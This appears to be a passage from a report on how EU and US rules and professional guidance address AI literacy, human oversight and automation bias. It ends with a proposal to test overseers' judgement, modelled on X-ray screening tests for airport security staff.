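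The stricter version didn't require a test either, which limits how much the change matters for appropriate trust. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of answers written before the amendment, states that employers didn't have to measure what their employees knew or obtain a certificate, and could keep an internal record of training instead. But the Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

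German guidance on the amended article goes a little further. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations keep records and regularly evaluate whether their training has met its objectives. An employer could aim for staff to reject more of a tool's wrong answers, and measure that, but it could also aim only for everyone to finish the course by a set date.

Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, conclude that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. They suggest this is partly because companies train people to be productive, whereas the law is about whether they understand how systems fail. They also advise against certificates for now, because there is no validated way to measure what employees have learned. The trials of AI training for consultants and doctors support this caution,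 since people who had taken a course still accepted many wrong answers.

### Awareness and competence

Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding but cover only high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. The 2026 regulation postponed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those of Article 14, for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection.

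The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article is unusual in naming automation bias directly, but it regulates what the provider makes possible. A provider could meet it with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, even if overseers didn't press the button when they should.

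Awareness is also a weak safeguard, since some of the spacecraft students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite the warning to always check.

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric systems that identify people, for example from a camera image. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The second check helps only if the second person hasn't simply been told that the first one agreed.

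The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Competence ought to include the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. But the article doesn't define competence or specify how an employer should establish it, so an inspector might see only a training record and a job description.

The same article requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. If an employer also recorded the overseer's decisions and later found out whether the overseer or the system was right, it could use these logs to calculate both over-reliance and under-reliance in ordinary work, though the law doesn't require it to.

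*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why human oversight is difficult for regulators to test. A checklist is simple to apply but may be weak evidence that oversight works. An experiment with real overseers would be stronger evidence, but it is expensive, its results depend on the setting, and it's unclear how often to repeat it. Velasco and colleagues propose a documented assessment of each overseer's competence, at least once a year or whenever the system changes. That would be an improvement, provided the assessment tested whether overseers catch wrong outputs rather than whether they can define automation bias.

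### American rules and professional guidance

The United States has no general AI literacy requirement, and its rules for clinical decision tools mainly cover the information that comes with them. A federal rule published in January 2024 requires developers of certified health record systems that supply predictive tools to let users see facts such as a tool's intended use, its training data and how well it performed in tests. These disclosures resemble the "Model Facts" label that Sendak and colleagues designed. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

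The information helps a hospital compare the test patients with its own. But a developer can comply even if no doctor opens the page, and the experiments on stated accuracy suggest that doctors who do open it might accept more advice, both good and bad.

An older law addresses reliance more directly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. Software that allows this review can remain exempt even if busy doctors never do it, and nobody has to find out how many skip it.

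Professional bodies put more weight on local testing. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals check tools against their own patients, monitor them after launch, report safety problems and train staff for their roles. The American College of Radiology runs a recognition programme, ARCH-AI, for departments that keep an inventory of their AI tools, document training and monitor performance. Both are voluntary. A department that followed them would have good evidence about its tools and a record of staff training, but not necessarily evidence that staff trust the tools appropriately.

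European law focuses more on the user and American guidance more on the tool's local performance, but none of these rules or schemes requires anyone to show that they can reject a tool's wrong advice and accept its right advice. A hospital can have its attendance records, manuals and performance labels in order even if its doctors accept everything the tool suggests.

Requiring tests of judgement is feasible, because airport security already does it. European aviation security law requires staff who screen luggage X-rays to be tested regularly on recognising dangerous objects. Airports also use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags during normal shifts, to see whether the screener stops the bag. The screener is told immediately afterwards that it was a test. An equivalent for radiologists would be an old scan with a wrong AI result attached, mixed into a training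 session or reading list in a way that couldn't affect a patient. The test should also include scans where the AI is right and most doctors are wrong, since using only AI errors would reward radiologists for rejecting every AI result.
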